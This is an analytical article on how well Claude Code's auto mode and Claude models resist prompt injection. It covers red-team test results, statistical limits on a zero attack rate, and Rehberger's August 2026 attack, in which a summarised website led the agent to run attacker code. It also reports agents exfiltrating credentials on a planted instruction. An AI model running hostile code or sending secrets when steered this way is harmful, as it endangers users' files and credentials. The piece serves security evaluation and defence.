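Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser integration, a thin layer of tools for controlling Chrome. This makes the models easier to compare, because neither had a better view of the page, but it leaves out whatever protections Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser extensions. Anthropic acknowledges that "these results should be viewed as a measurement of the underlying model".

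The comparison with Codex has other limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on tasks that involved using a browser through screenshots than on tasks where tools returned text, so its overall rate depends partly on the mix of tasks and might differ for a developer who never lets Codex use a browser. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before the post, which could change the results. The reasoning settings did not obviously favour Claude, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum and the Claude models ran at "high".

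This test is better evidence than one a company runs on its own product with its own attacks. An outside firm ran it, the scenarios were new to Anthropic, a competitor faced the same attacks, and Anthropic published the main caveats alongside the result. Willison's wish for more independent confirmation is still reasonable, since Anthropic paid for the test and announced the results.

### How little auto mode had to stop

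Anthropic compared auto mode with an unguarded model to illustrate the value of several layers of defence. For Claude, the comparison hardly shows this, because the models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, leaving only about two successes for it to prevent. If auto mode had made no difference, both successes would still have occurred in the unguarded runs about one time in four.

The Codex results are more informative about a review mode, because more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without one. Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42. Auto mode might do as well or better with a model that vulnerable, but this test can't show it. The test mainly shows that the three Claude models resisted these attacks with or without auto mode.

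Better evidence for auto mode comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results that Anthropic published with the model. One test used 129 browser environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, people hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. Anthropic had kept the environments out of training and chosen ones in which the agent was certain to see the attack. A program checked whether the attack had worked. Each environment allowed ten attempts, and the agent ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work.

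| Model, with extended thinking | Success rate without safeguards | Scenarios broken | Success rate with auto mode | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The rows for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are the strongest evidence for auto mode. Roughly 400 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 on its own, and one succeeded with auto mode on, so auto mode evidently can stop many attacks that get past a model. The Opus 5 row, which produced the headlines, is weaker evidence because the model had already stopped most of the attacks.

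Even the stronger rows don't show how much of the improvement comes from auto mode's input probe and how much from its action classifier. The figures without safeguards exclude both, and the figures with auto mode include both. Anthropic says Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so no customer uses it under the conditions that produced the 31.5% figure.

Some safeguards work much better than others. In an earlier chart, Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. The older set made almost no difference, so knowing that a product has safeguards is not much use without a measurement of those particular safeguards.

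For coding, the main use of Claude Code, the Opus 5 system card gives results with probes but none with auto mode. Shade, an automated red-teaming tool from the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios. With probes on, the success rate fell to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell to four.

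The action classifier might have stopped those remaining attacks. In a separate exercise described in the August post, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the classifier would miss. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. The classifier still misses some harmful actions, so a zero per cent result also depends on the model and the probes, or on the attacker not finding those actions.

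### Unseen attacks are not adaptive attacks

Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the published results. Anthropic points out that every model in the test therefore faced attacks it had not seen before. This prevents one kind of misleading result, in which a model does well because its developer trained it on the test.

But the attacker hadn't seen the models either. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries something against the system under test, looks at how the attempt failed and revises it. The 720 attempts were fixed attacks, meaning that nobody rewrote one after Opus 5 or auto mode had blocked it.

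The published figures don't show which way the choice of Opus 4.7 pushed the results. Attacks developed on one Claude model might transfer best to its close relatives, which would have made the test harder for Anthropic than for OpenAI. But Anthropic also had more reason than anyone to find and fix Opus 4.7's weaknesses before releasing its successors. An attack that relied on a weakness Anthropic had fixed would fail against the new models, and that failure would reveal little about the new models' own weaknesses.

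Anthropic warns in its system card that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security." It cites Nasr and colleagues' *The attacker moves second* (2025), which argues that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against prompt injection. But Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be detected.

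That is fair for an attack on one particular company's agent, but less convincing for Claude Code on a developer's laptop. Anyone can install Claude Code and practise on it before planting the text in a public project, and the victim would see only the final version. Anthropic might notice the practice on its own servers, but the Trajectory Labs test did not include that safeguard.

The tests in the system card also don't divide clearly into fixed and adaptive. In the coding test, Shade learned from earlier models on the same 40 scenarios before Anthropic used it against newer models, so the attacker was well adapted to the scenarios but not to Opus 5. Anthropic also classes the browser test as adaptive, although it describes the environments as already containing the attacks. In the computer use test, where the agent operates a graphical interface, Anthropic optimised the attacker directly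 against the 14 test cases. Opus 5 did well in this test, with the attacker succeeding in one of the 14 scenarios, both with and without probes.

### An earlier zero, in coding

Anthropic had reported a zero before. In February 2026, its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 0% attack success rate in a constrained coding environment, across 200 attempts and without any extra safeguards. The same card had much worse figures for computer use with extended thinking. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. (These last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in the later computer use test.)

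Both tests used Opus 4.6, so the difference in results came from the setting and the attacks. A screenshot may offer more places to hide an instruction, or the attacks for that setting may have been better. Someone who had seen only the coding result could have wrongly concluded that the model was immune to prompt injection.

The zero in coding didn't carry over to later tests either. Within months, Anthropic's Opus 5 system card gave the newer Opus 4.8 an attack success rate in coding of 7.03% with extended thinking and 17.44% without it. A stronger attacker or harder scenarios seem a more likely explanation than Opus 4.8 being worse than Opus 4.6 at resisting injections, because VentureBeat reports that browser attack rates without safeguards fell with each generation of models up to Opus 4.8. Either way, the zero was measured for a particular model against a particular attacker.

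### Gray Swan's benchmark

The Opus 5 system card's most useful comparison between companies uses Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants in a red-teaming competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tool use. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models.

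This set of attacks is fixed, but people found them by attacking leading models, and Gray Swan's selection favours the ones that transfer between models. The benchmark estimates the probability that an attacker will succeed at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
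| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

For a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards, while the other companies' models ran through their public services, which may have had some. This difference should put Claude at a disadvantage, if it has any effect. Opus 5's lead is large enough to take seriously and is in the same direction as the Trajectory Labs result.

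The ranking of the Claude models changes more from test to test. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in the browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate was 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was second best on the benchmark but nearly as easy to attack as Opus 4.8 in the browser. A single score for resistance to prompt injection would hide these differences.

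Gray Swan's benchmark replaced an older one that Anthropic had stopped reporting because it was "saturated", meaning that Claude models scored at or near the maximum. The Trajectory Labs scenarios were already close to saturated for Claude when Anthropic published them, since the unguarded models were at 0.09%. The scenarios still distinguished Claude from GPT-5.6 Sol, but could do little to distinguish one Claude model or safeguard from another.

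### Newer models and other companies

Anthropic has since released models that were not in the Trajectory Labs test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is a little more cautious, reporting that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions, so the improvement isn't uniform. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and its system card also has a prompt injection section, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in a review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The August zero applies only to Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so anyone using Claude Code with the newer models would need to look at the results for those models.

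OpenAI reports robustness scores, in which higher is better. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection only through known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The company has since put more effort into finding new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. The paper introduces an automated red-teamer trained through self-play to find weaknesses before release.

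Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones in October. If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. Comparing this with the 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol does not show that the risk halved, because the two tests used different scenarios, attacks and safeguards, and perhaps a different definition of success.

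Google has published less data that a reader could compare. VentureBeat found that the model card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute attack success rates. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, describes its own benchmark as the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding attacks that others miss. But if the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon had a zero per cent attack success rate on every other known benchmark that tested it, and a different set of attacks produced a higher rate.

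### How much a zero can rule out

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Statisticians instead work out how high the rate could be without making the result surprising. Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The probability of seeing no success in *n* attempts is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

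(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 720, the upper bound is about 0.42%. If the true rate were higher, at least one attack would have succeeded in more than 95% of tests of this size. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

Trajectory Labs made the 720 attempts by running each of 72 scenarios ten times. If a model identifies a piece of planted text as an attack on the first run, it will probably do so on the other nine, so those runs add little information. If all ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, the test has only 72 independent results. The upper bound is then about 4.1%, nearly ten times higher than with 720 independent results, and it applies to the share of scenarios in which the attack works.

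The truth is presumably between the two bounds, but the larger one deserves a lot of weight. In the computer use test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded without safeguards, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attack worked about 7.5% of the time in that scenario.

An attack with a 7.5% success rate has about a 46% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten runs could easily miss it. The Trajectory Labs result would not be especially surprising even if three of the 72 scenarios had a weakness of this size. With four such scenarios, the chance of seeing no successes would drop below 5%.

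Older results show the same clustering on a larger scale. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt and 63% with 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of the 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and repeated attempts on the hard ones mostly failed.

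Combining the results for the three Claude models hardly tightens the 4.1% upper bound, because the models faced the same 72 scenarios and come from one company that probably trains them in similar ways. If the attempts were independent, no success in 2,160 of them would give an upper bound of about 0.14%.

The browser result in the Opus 5 system card is somewhat stronger by this measure because it covers more scenarios. With no successes in 1,290 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.23% if the attempts are independent, or 2.3% if only the 129 scenarios are. Results for Opus 4.8 show why the bound matters. VentureBeat reports that in May 2026 no attacks on the model succeeded in 129 browser environments with safeguards on and extended thinking off. The Opus 5 system card later reported one successful attack on the same model, with auto mode on and thinking off. The safeguards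 may have differed between the two tests, but a small, constant risk would also occasionally produce a change from zero to one.

A rate below these bounds could still matter to users. Anthropic notes that a single piece of planted text on a public page can affect any agent that processes it. At a rate of 0.42%, an attack would succeed against about 42 of every 10,000 agents that read the text. The test gave no evidence that the true rate is that high, but it can't rule it out.

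These calculations also assume that the scenarios resemble the attacks people will face. Trajectory Labs could not have drawn its 72 scenarios at random from future attacks, so the bounds apply only to attacks of the same kind and quality as those in the test. An adaptive attacker might succeed more often, and the formula can't account for that.

None of these bounds applies to trojan-style code execution, because all 72 scenarios used indirect prompt injection. With no trojan-style attempts, the formula gives a range of 0% to 100% for the success rate.

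## The August 2026 code execution case and the dispute over its name

On 26 August 2026, nineteen days after Anthropic announced the zero result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Claude Code had run an attacker's code in auto mode after being asked to summarise a website. He said the code came with downloaded material and that Claude Code ran it without any written instruction to do so. The model was Claude Opus 5, one of the three that had resisted all 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test. Willison wrote about the finding the next day and called Rehberger one of the most credible prompt injection researchers working today.

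According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page*, the code opened the calculator, a common harmless way to prove that an attacker could run anything. In another version, the code started a second Claude Code session with its own tools, and that session wrote files to the user's home folder. A real attacker could have used the same access to copy private files.

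In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The classifier had already allowed the step that started the program. Crosley suggests in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that cleaning up after an attack looks a lot like destruction to a classifier.

### Ten successes in fifteen runs

Rehberger tested three variants five times each and reported success rates of 60% to 80%. The 80% figure that Willison and The Next Web mention is for the best variant, which succeeded in four of its five runs, only one more than each of the others. The table uses Crosley's counts and adds the range of true success rates compatible with each count.

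| Variant | Successful runs | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Second attack, first configuration | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Second attack, second configuration | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| All runs together | 10 of 15 | 38% to 88% |

These are approximate 95% confidence intervals. For three successes in five runs, the interval excludes any success rate so low that three or more successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and any rate so high that three or fewer would be equally unusual. The narrower range in the last row assumes that all the variants work about equally well, and five runs of each are too few to check that.

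Even at a 15% success rate, an attacker who got seven people to give the page to Claude Code could expect about one success, so the uncertainty about the rate doesn't cast doubt on whether the attack works.

The figures don't show how often Claude Code runs hostile code in ordinary use, because Rehberger designed the attack around how this model tends to behave. He called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive." They also describe only the finished attack, not any trial and error behind it, so they don't show how hard it would be to develop another.

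### Prompt injection, trojan or confused environment

Rehberger presented the attack as indirect prompt injection. One commenter on the discussion site Hacker News disagreed with that label because the attack doesn't make the agent malicious, and described it as a trojan meant to trick Claude. The commenter added that Rehberger's article also discusses this point, so the two may disagree less than their labels suggest.

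On the site Lobsters, the user hyperpape objected that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", agreed in an update on 30 August. He called the exploit "more of a confused environment attack", meaning that it results from the nature of the agent's surroundings. The phrase resembles "confused deputy", an older security term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority.

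The prompt injection label can mislead people about what happened. The security company Security Arsenal told readers that the web page contained embedded instructions from the attacker. The Next Web concludes that a model with tools will follow what it reads, although the attack it describes doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Someone who believed either account might try to filter out planted commands, but as Crosley points out, a classifier looking for injected instructions would have found none.

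The answers to the five questions for classifying mixed cases support hyperpape's view. The model had taken several turns before any hostile code ran, so this wasn't a harness flaw. The attacker's text didn't ask for the harmful step, and the user would have suffered no damage if the code had been harmless.

Whether the agent's goal changed is more debatable. The user wanted a summary, and most people wouldn't expect that to involve running code, though they might expect it of the security testing in the Friendly Fire case. But Rehberger's agent ran code as its own way to reach the material it was supposed to summarise, so it was still working on the summary.

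Claude tried to stop the hostile program in only a few runs, but those attempts also suggest that its goal hadn't changed. A hijacked agent that had adopted the attacker's goal would have had no reason to stop the program.

It is less clear whether the attack would have worked without the attacker's words. The website and the downloaded material had to make the agent's next steps seem sensible, and an agent that found the same files with no explanation might have ignored them. Descriptive text can make such steps seem sensible without giving any orders, as the setup notes in the 0DIN demonstration did.

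Overall, the answers suggest that Rehberger's attack was trojan-style code execution. The attack also does not meet Anthropic's definition of prompt injection, which requires planted instructions that redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.

The version that started a second Claude Code session is more complicated, because the hostile code gave the new agent its task. That agent worked for the attacker, but the attacker's code was already running on the machine and could act as the user.

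Willison's term is better than "trojan" at showing how the surroundings made an ordinary action dangerous, without anyone having to persuade the agent to run a particular program. But it is so broad that it could also cover agent data injection, which needs no hostile code. "Trojan-style code execution" is more useful for choosing defences because it identifies what has to be contained.

Rehberger's label is still defensible under the broad definition of prompt injection, since outside content steered the agent towards harm.

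### Does the finding contradict the zero?

Rehberger's finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's 0.00% result, whatever people call the attack, because Anthropic reported what happened in 720 particular attempts and his attack wasn't among them. Crosley likewise says that both results can be true. Security Arsenal, however, wrote that the finding "directly contradicts" Anthropic's result.

If the attack counts as prompt injection, it is one the test missed, which would be a good reason to doubt that the zero applies more widely, but not to doubt the count itself. The two success rates also measure different things, because Trajectory Labs ran a fixed set of attacks developed against an older model, while Rehberger repeated an attack he had designed for Opus 5. Combining them into "10 successes in 735 attempts" would be meaningless.

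The finding is a bigger problem for some broader claims by Anthropic's staff. In July, Cat Wu told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". A working attack contradicts that statement if read literally. Wu then made a narrower claim, that auto mode was far safer than the average human reviewer for the main risks, such as prompt injection and data theft. Fifteen runs without a human comparison can't refute that.

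According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, Anthropic's Boris Cherny had written that layered defences could reduce indirect prompt injection on unseen attacks to approximately zero. Rehberger's attack is a counterexample to that claim if prompt injection is defined broadly. The claim holds under the narrow definition, but only because it then excludes a kind of attack that could do users just as much harm.

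### Anthropic's reply and what it had said before

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, Anthropic called auto mode a convenience feature, "not a security guarantee", and described the classifier behind it as "best-effort". According to Crosley, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and did not treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix.

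Crosley also attributes to Anthropic the views that a classifier can't be expected to catch determined attacks made up of individually harmless steps, and that the real boundary is operating system isolation together with egress control. The Next Web presents both views as Rehberger's interpretation. Crosley and The Next Web both rely on Rehberger's written account of a private exchange, so it is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic said.

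The reply fits Anthropic's earlier caveats. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature in March 2026, Anthropic described a classifier that checks tool calls for dangers including "malicious code execution". But it warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when Claude didn't know enough about the user's environment, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

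In its post about building auto mode, Anthropic reported that the full classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had dangerously exceeded its user's wishes. One would expect that from a "best-effort" system. The figure doesn't predict how often an attack like Rehberger's would get through, because the classifier has since changed and none of those actions came from an outside attacker.

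In the August post that made auto mode the default, Anthropic no longer recommended an isolated environment. It argued that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It still warned that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

These statements are logically consistent, because a system can be safer than an inattentive person and still offer no guarantee. Rehberger nevertheless saw the zero and the reply to his report as mixed messages. Crosley thinks that the reply was honest but that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product.

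The criticism of the marketing is fair. Many people who use a default never read the documentation, and someone who hears about a zero per cent attack success rate could easily conclude that isolation is unnecessary. A commenter on Hacker News similarly argued that auto mode gives people a false sense of security and that the same attack would be comparatively harmless in a sandbox.

It is unknown how many people have skipped a sandbox because of auto mode. Some users were taking larger risks before auto mode. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks, which is less safe than auto mode.

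### Would a person have stopped it?

Another commenter argued that the attack had nothing to do with auto mode and would work perfectly in manual mode, or even without Claude, if someone gave a person similar files and waited for a mistake. The commenter had no test to support this, but the claim about manual mode is plausible. The permission prompts would have shown a series of ordinary-looking commands, and the user would have had to work out their combined effect.

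Anthropic's own research suggests that people are poor at spotting even obvious danger in permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while auto mode blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers rejected.

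People also became less careful as they saw more prompts. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The test environment may have made them less cautious than they would be with their own files. Even so, the gap between people and auto mode is large enough to be good evidence that auto mode is better at catching visibly dangerous commands.

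The study doesn't show how well the testers or auto mode would do against Rehberger's attack, in which no single command looked dangerous. The testers would presumably have caught even fewer such commands, but the 89% figure for auto mode doesn't apply to that attack.

Anthropic's figures from real use have a similar limit. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may use the two modes for different work, which could explain some of the difference. The figures also measure harm that agents did without clear direction from the user, not resistance to a planned attack.

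A very careful reviewer might do better than the testers. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who had been carefully approving every action. But there is no evidence that such a person would have recognised this attack from the commands alone.

The comparison with a human developer is weaker than the one with manual mode. A person who wanted a summary of an awkward website might have given up, while the agent kept looking for a way to read it. One commenter noted that everyone gets the same Claude model, so an attacker who learns its habits can use them against many people. Human developers also make mistakes, but their behavior varies more from person to person.

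Manual mode would also have helped once Claude noticed the compromise, because the user could have approved the cleanup. This is sometimes possible in auto mode too. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation, as it stood in November, a user can review a blocked action and let Claude retry it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user for approval. These options help little if the user has left the agent alone for several hours, because the hostile program may do its damage long before anyone returns.

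### What Anthropic changed afterwards

The Next Web reported that Anthropic had not publicly addressed the finding as of 1 September. On 1 and 2 September, the company released new versions of Claude Code that included changes to auto mode. Crosley lists a rule against automatically approving certain ways of evading network limits or obtaining cloud credentials, and a prompt before Claude first reads a file outside its working folders. Another change is an option that makes unattended sessions refuse anything that would otherwise need a person's approval.

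Crosley points out that the release notes contain no claim that any of this would have stopped Rehberger's attack. The file-reading prompt probably wouldn't have. According to Anthropic's documentation, it applies when Claude uses its own tools to read or search files, so a hostile program that is already running could still read the same files directly. The new rules might stop Claude from taking some dangerous actions, but only if the classifier recognises them.

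The November documentation also lists "downloading and executing code" among the actions the classifier blocks by default, which describes the outcome of Rehberger's attack quite well. But the classifier doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, so it may not detect that an ordinary-looking action will run code from a stranger.

According to the same page, auto mode "does not guarantee safety", which is close to the reply Rehberger relayed. By then, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers. In the announcement, Anthropic described auto mode as letting safe actions go ahead and blocking risky ones.

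Rehberger's success rates apply to Opus 5 and the version of Claude Code he tested in August. A newer model could have quite different rates, even if it is no better at spotting hostile code, because an attack built around one model's behavior can fail when that behavior changes.

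## Judging overall risk from separate attack rates

Anyone deciding whether to leave an agent running on untrusted material needs to know how likely it is that some attack, of any kind, will succeed. That depends not only on the success rate for prompt injection but also on how well other kinds of attack work and how often the agent encounters each of them.

For a single task, let *e*₁ be the chance that the agent meets injected instructions, and *s*₁ the chance that they succeed if it does. Let *e*₂ and *s*₂ be the matching figures for trojan-style code, and *e*₃ and *s*₃ those for harness flaws. If the three kinds of attack are independent of each other, then:

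risk = 1 − (1 − *e*₁*s*₁)(1 − *e*₂*s*₂)(1 − *e*₃*s*₃)

Each bracket is the chance of finishing the task without a successful attack of one kind, and their product is the chance of avoiding all three. When the numbers are small, the risk is roughly the sum *e*₁*s*₁ + *e*₂*s*₂ + *e*₃*s*₃. Reducing the success rate of prompt injection to zero removes the first term and leaves the other two unchanged.

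### An invented example

Suppose an agent encounters injected instructions in one task out of 1,000 and hostile code equally often. Suppose also that hostile code succeeds 60% of the time and that the harness has no flaws. These figures are invented only to show how the formula behaves.

If injected instructions succeed 5% of the time, the risk of a successful attack is about 0.065% per task. Over 1,000 tasks it is 1 − (1 − 0.00065)^1000, or about 48%. If the vendor then cuts the injection success rate, *s*₁, to zero, the 48% falls only to about 45%. The vendor could truthfully announce that prompt injection no longer succeeds, even though its customers would be almost as likely as before to suffer a successful attack.

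The table adds some variations, which are also invented.

| Case | *e*₁ | *s*₁ | *e*₂ | *s*₂ | Risk over 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% | 60% | 48% |
| Injection never succeeds | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 60% | 45% |
| Hostile code succeeds half as often | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |
| Hostile code is 100 times rarer | 0.1% | 5% | 0.001% | 60% | 5.4% |
| Hostile code is 100 times rarer and injection never succeeds | 0.1% | 0% | 0.001% | 60% | 0.6% |
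| Injection never succeeds and its attackers all switch to hostile code | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 60% | 70% |

Reducing the success rate of prompt injection to zero can remove a great deal of the overall risk or very little, depending on how often agents meet each kind of attack. If prompt injection succeeds 5% of the time and hostile code 60%, the two contribute equally to the risk when agents meet injected text 12 times as often as hostile code. If they meet it 100 times as often, stopping prompt injection removes almost nine-tenths of the risk.

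Real exposure rates for coding agents are unpublished. The closest figure is Nakibly and Babo's minimum of about one hidden injection per 3.3 million items on GitHub, but an agent may read hundreds of items during one task or none. A vendor whose probes scan every tool result could at least publish how often they raise an alarm. Hostile code is harder to count because an unnoticed attack raises no alarm.

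Exposure also changes when defences change, because attackers can move to an easier route. In the last row of the table, the risk rises to 70% even though the model has become immune to planted instructions. Attackers are unlikely to switch completely, since someone who can post a bug report can't necessarily get a package into a project. Still, exposure rates measured before a new defence would be a poor guide to the rates afterwards.

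The independence assumption fails for some mixed attacks. In the attack on Cline's project, a planted instruction led the agent to install a hostile package. Counting that attack twice, as an injection and as hostile code, would overstate the risk. It is better to treat such a chain as one attack with its own success rate.

The formula also counts every success equally. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, shows why this matters. CAISI tried to make an agent built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely, and the script was both likely to run and very damaging. Someone comparing two products would want to multiply each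 *es* by the expected loss.

### What each safeguard can observe or limit

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, distinguishes defences that affect what a model tends to do from defences that limit what it can do. The table applies that distinction to the three kinds of attack. For harness flaws, it assumes the code runs before the model acts.

| Safeguard | What it observes or limits | Injected instructions | Trojan-style code | Harness flaws |
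|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Text the model reads | Strong but fallible | Helps if the model reads the code before running it | No effect |
| Input probe | Results of tool calls | Warns the model | Weak, since the code need not contain instructions | No effect |
| Action classifier | User's messages and proposed tool calls | Blocks many actions the user didn't ask for | Weak when the call fits the request | No effect |
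| Human approval | Command shown in the prompt | Weak in practice | Weak when the command looks ordinary | No effect if no prompt appears |
| Version pinning | Which version the harness installs | Little effect | Stops a later substitution | Helps if the harness checks the pin |
| Sandbox | Files and processes that running code can reach | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage if it surrounds the harness |
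| Egress control | Network addresses that code can contact | Limits theft | Limits theft | Limits theft if it covers the harness |
| Withheld credentials | Secrets within reach | Limits theft | Limits theft | Limits theft if the harness can't read them either |

The action classifier's rules show how hard it is to recognize hostile code from a tool call. Anthropic said in March 2026 that the default rules blocked running code copied from outside projects but allowed installing packages that the user's project already listed as dependencies. Without an exception like this, auto mode would obstruct one of the most common tasks in programming. But if a listed package is hostile, the call to install it looks the same as a call to install a safe one.

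Version pinning has the opposite weakness. Anthropic points out that anything an agent brings in from outside can carry both hostile code and injected instructions. Pinning the version, checking signatures and reviewing the source protect against hostile code but not injected instructions. Pinning also doesn't help if the chosen version was already hostile, and it works only for tools installed locally, because the owner of a remote service can change what it does at any time after the user has approved it.

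Sandboxes, egress control and withheld credentials don't depend on recognising an attack. Anthropic learned why this matters in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that included, among routine instructions, one to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions.

The instruction had come from the user, so a defence that compares actions with the user's request would have found no mismatch. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have worked. The classifier's absolute rule against sending sensitive data outside covers some of these cases, but the classifier still has to recognise what a command will send.

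An agent can use a service without holding the credential for it. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu describes a system for Claude Code's remote environments that adds a credential only when the agent makes a request to the relevant service. This prevents a planted instruction or a hostile program from copying the credential from the agent's environment. An attacker might still misuse the service through the agent during the session, so the credential should also have narrow permissions.

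### What human approval adds to auto mode

The weak rating for human approval is based largely on Anthropic's study of paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Auto mode stopped 89%, and its block rate stayed flat as sessions went on.

Based on the published counts, requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped barely more dangerous commands than auto mode alone. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers rejected only six of those 116. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

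If people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught fewer, which suggests that commands that are hard for the classifier to judge are hard for people too. In general, multiplying the separate miss rates of layered defences underestimates the overall miss rate when the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

The study covered only visibly dangerous commands, so it doesn't compare how often testers and auto mode stop harmless ones. Anthropic found in an earlier test that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but there is no matching figure for the testers. The study also didn't compare either kind of approval with a sandbox.

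Outside a study, users of manual mode may never see the relevant approval prompt. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run anything, which is nearly the same in practice. Auto mode ignores these broad rules so that the classifier can check the commands.

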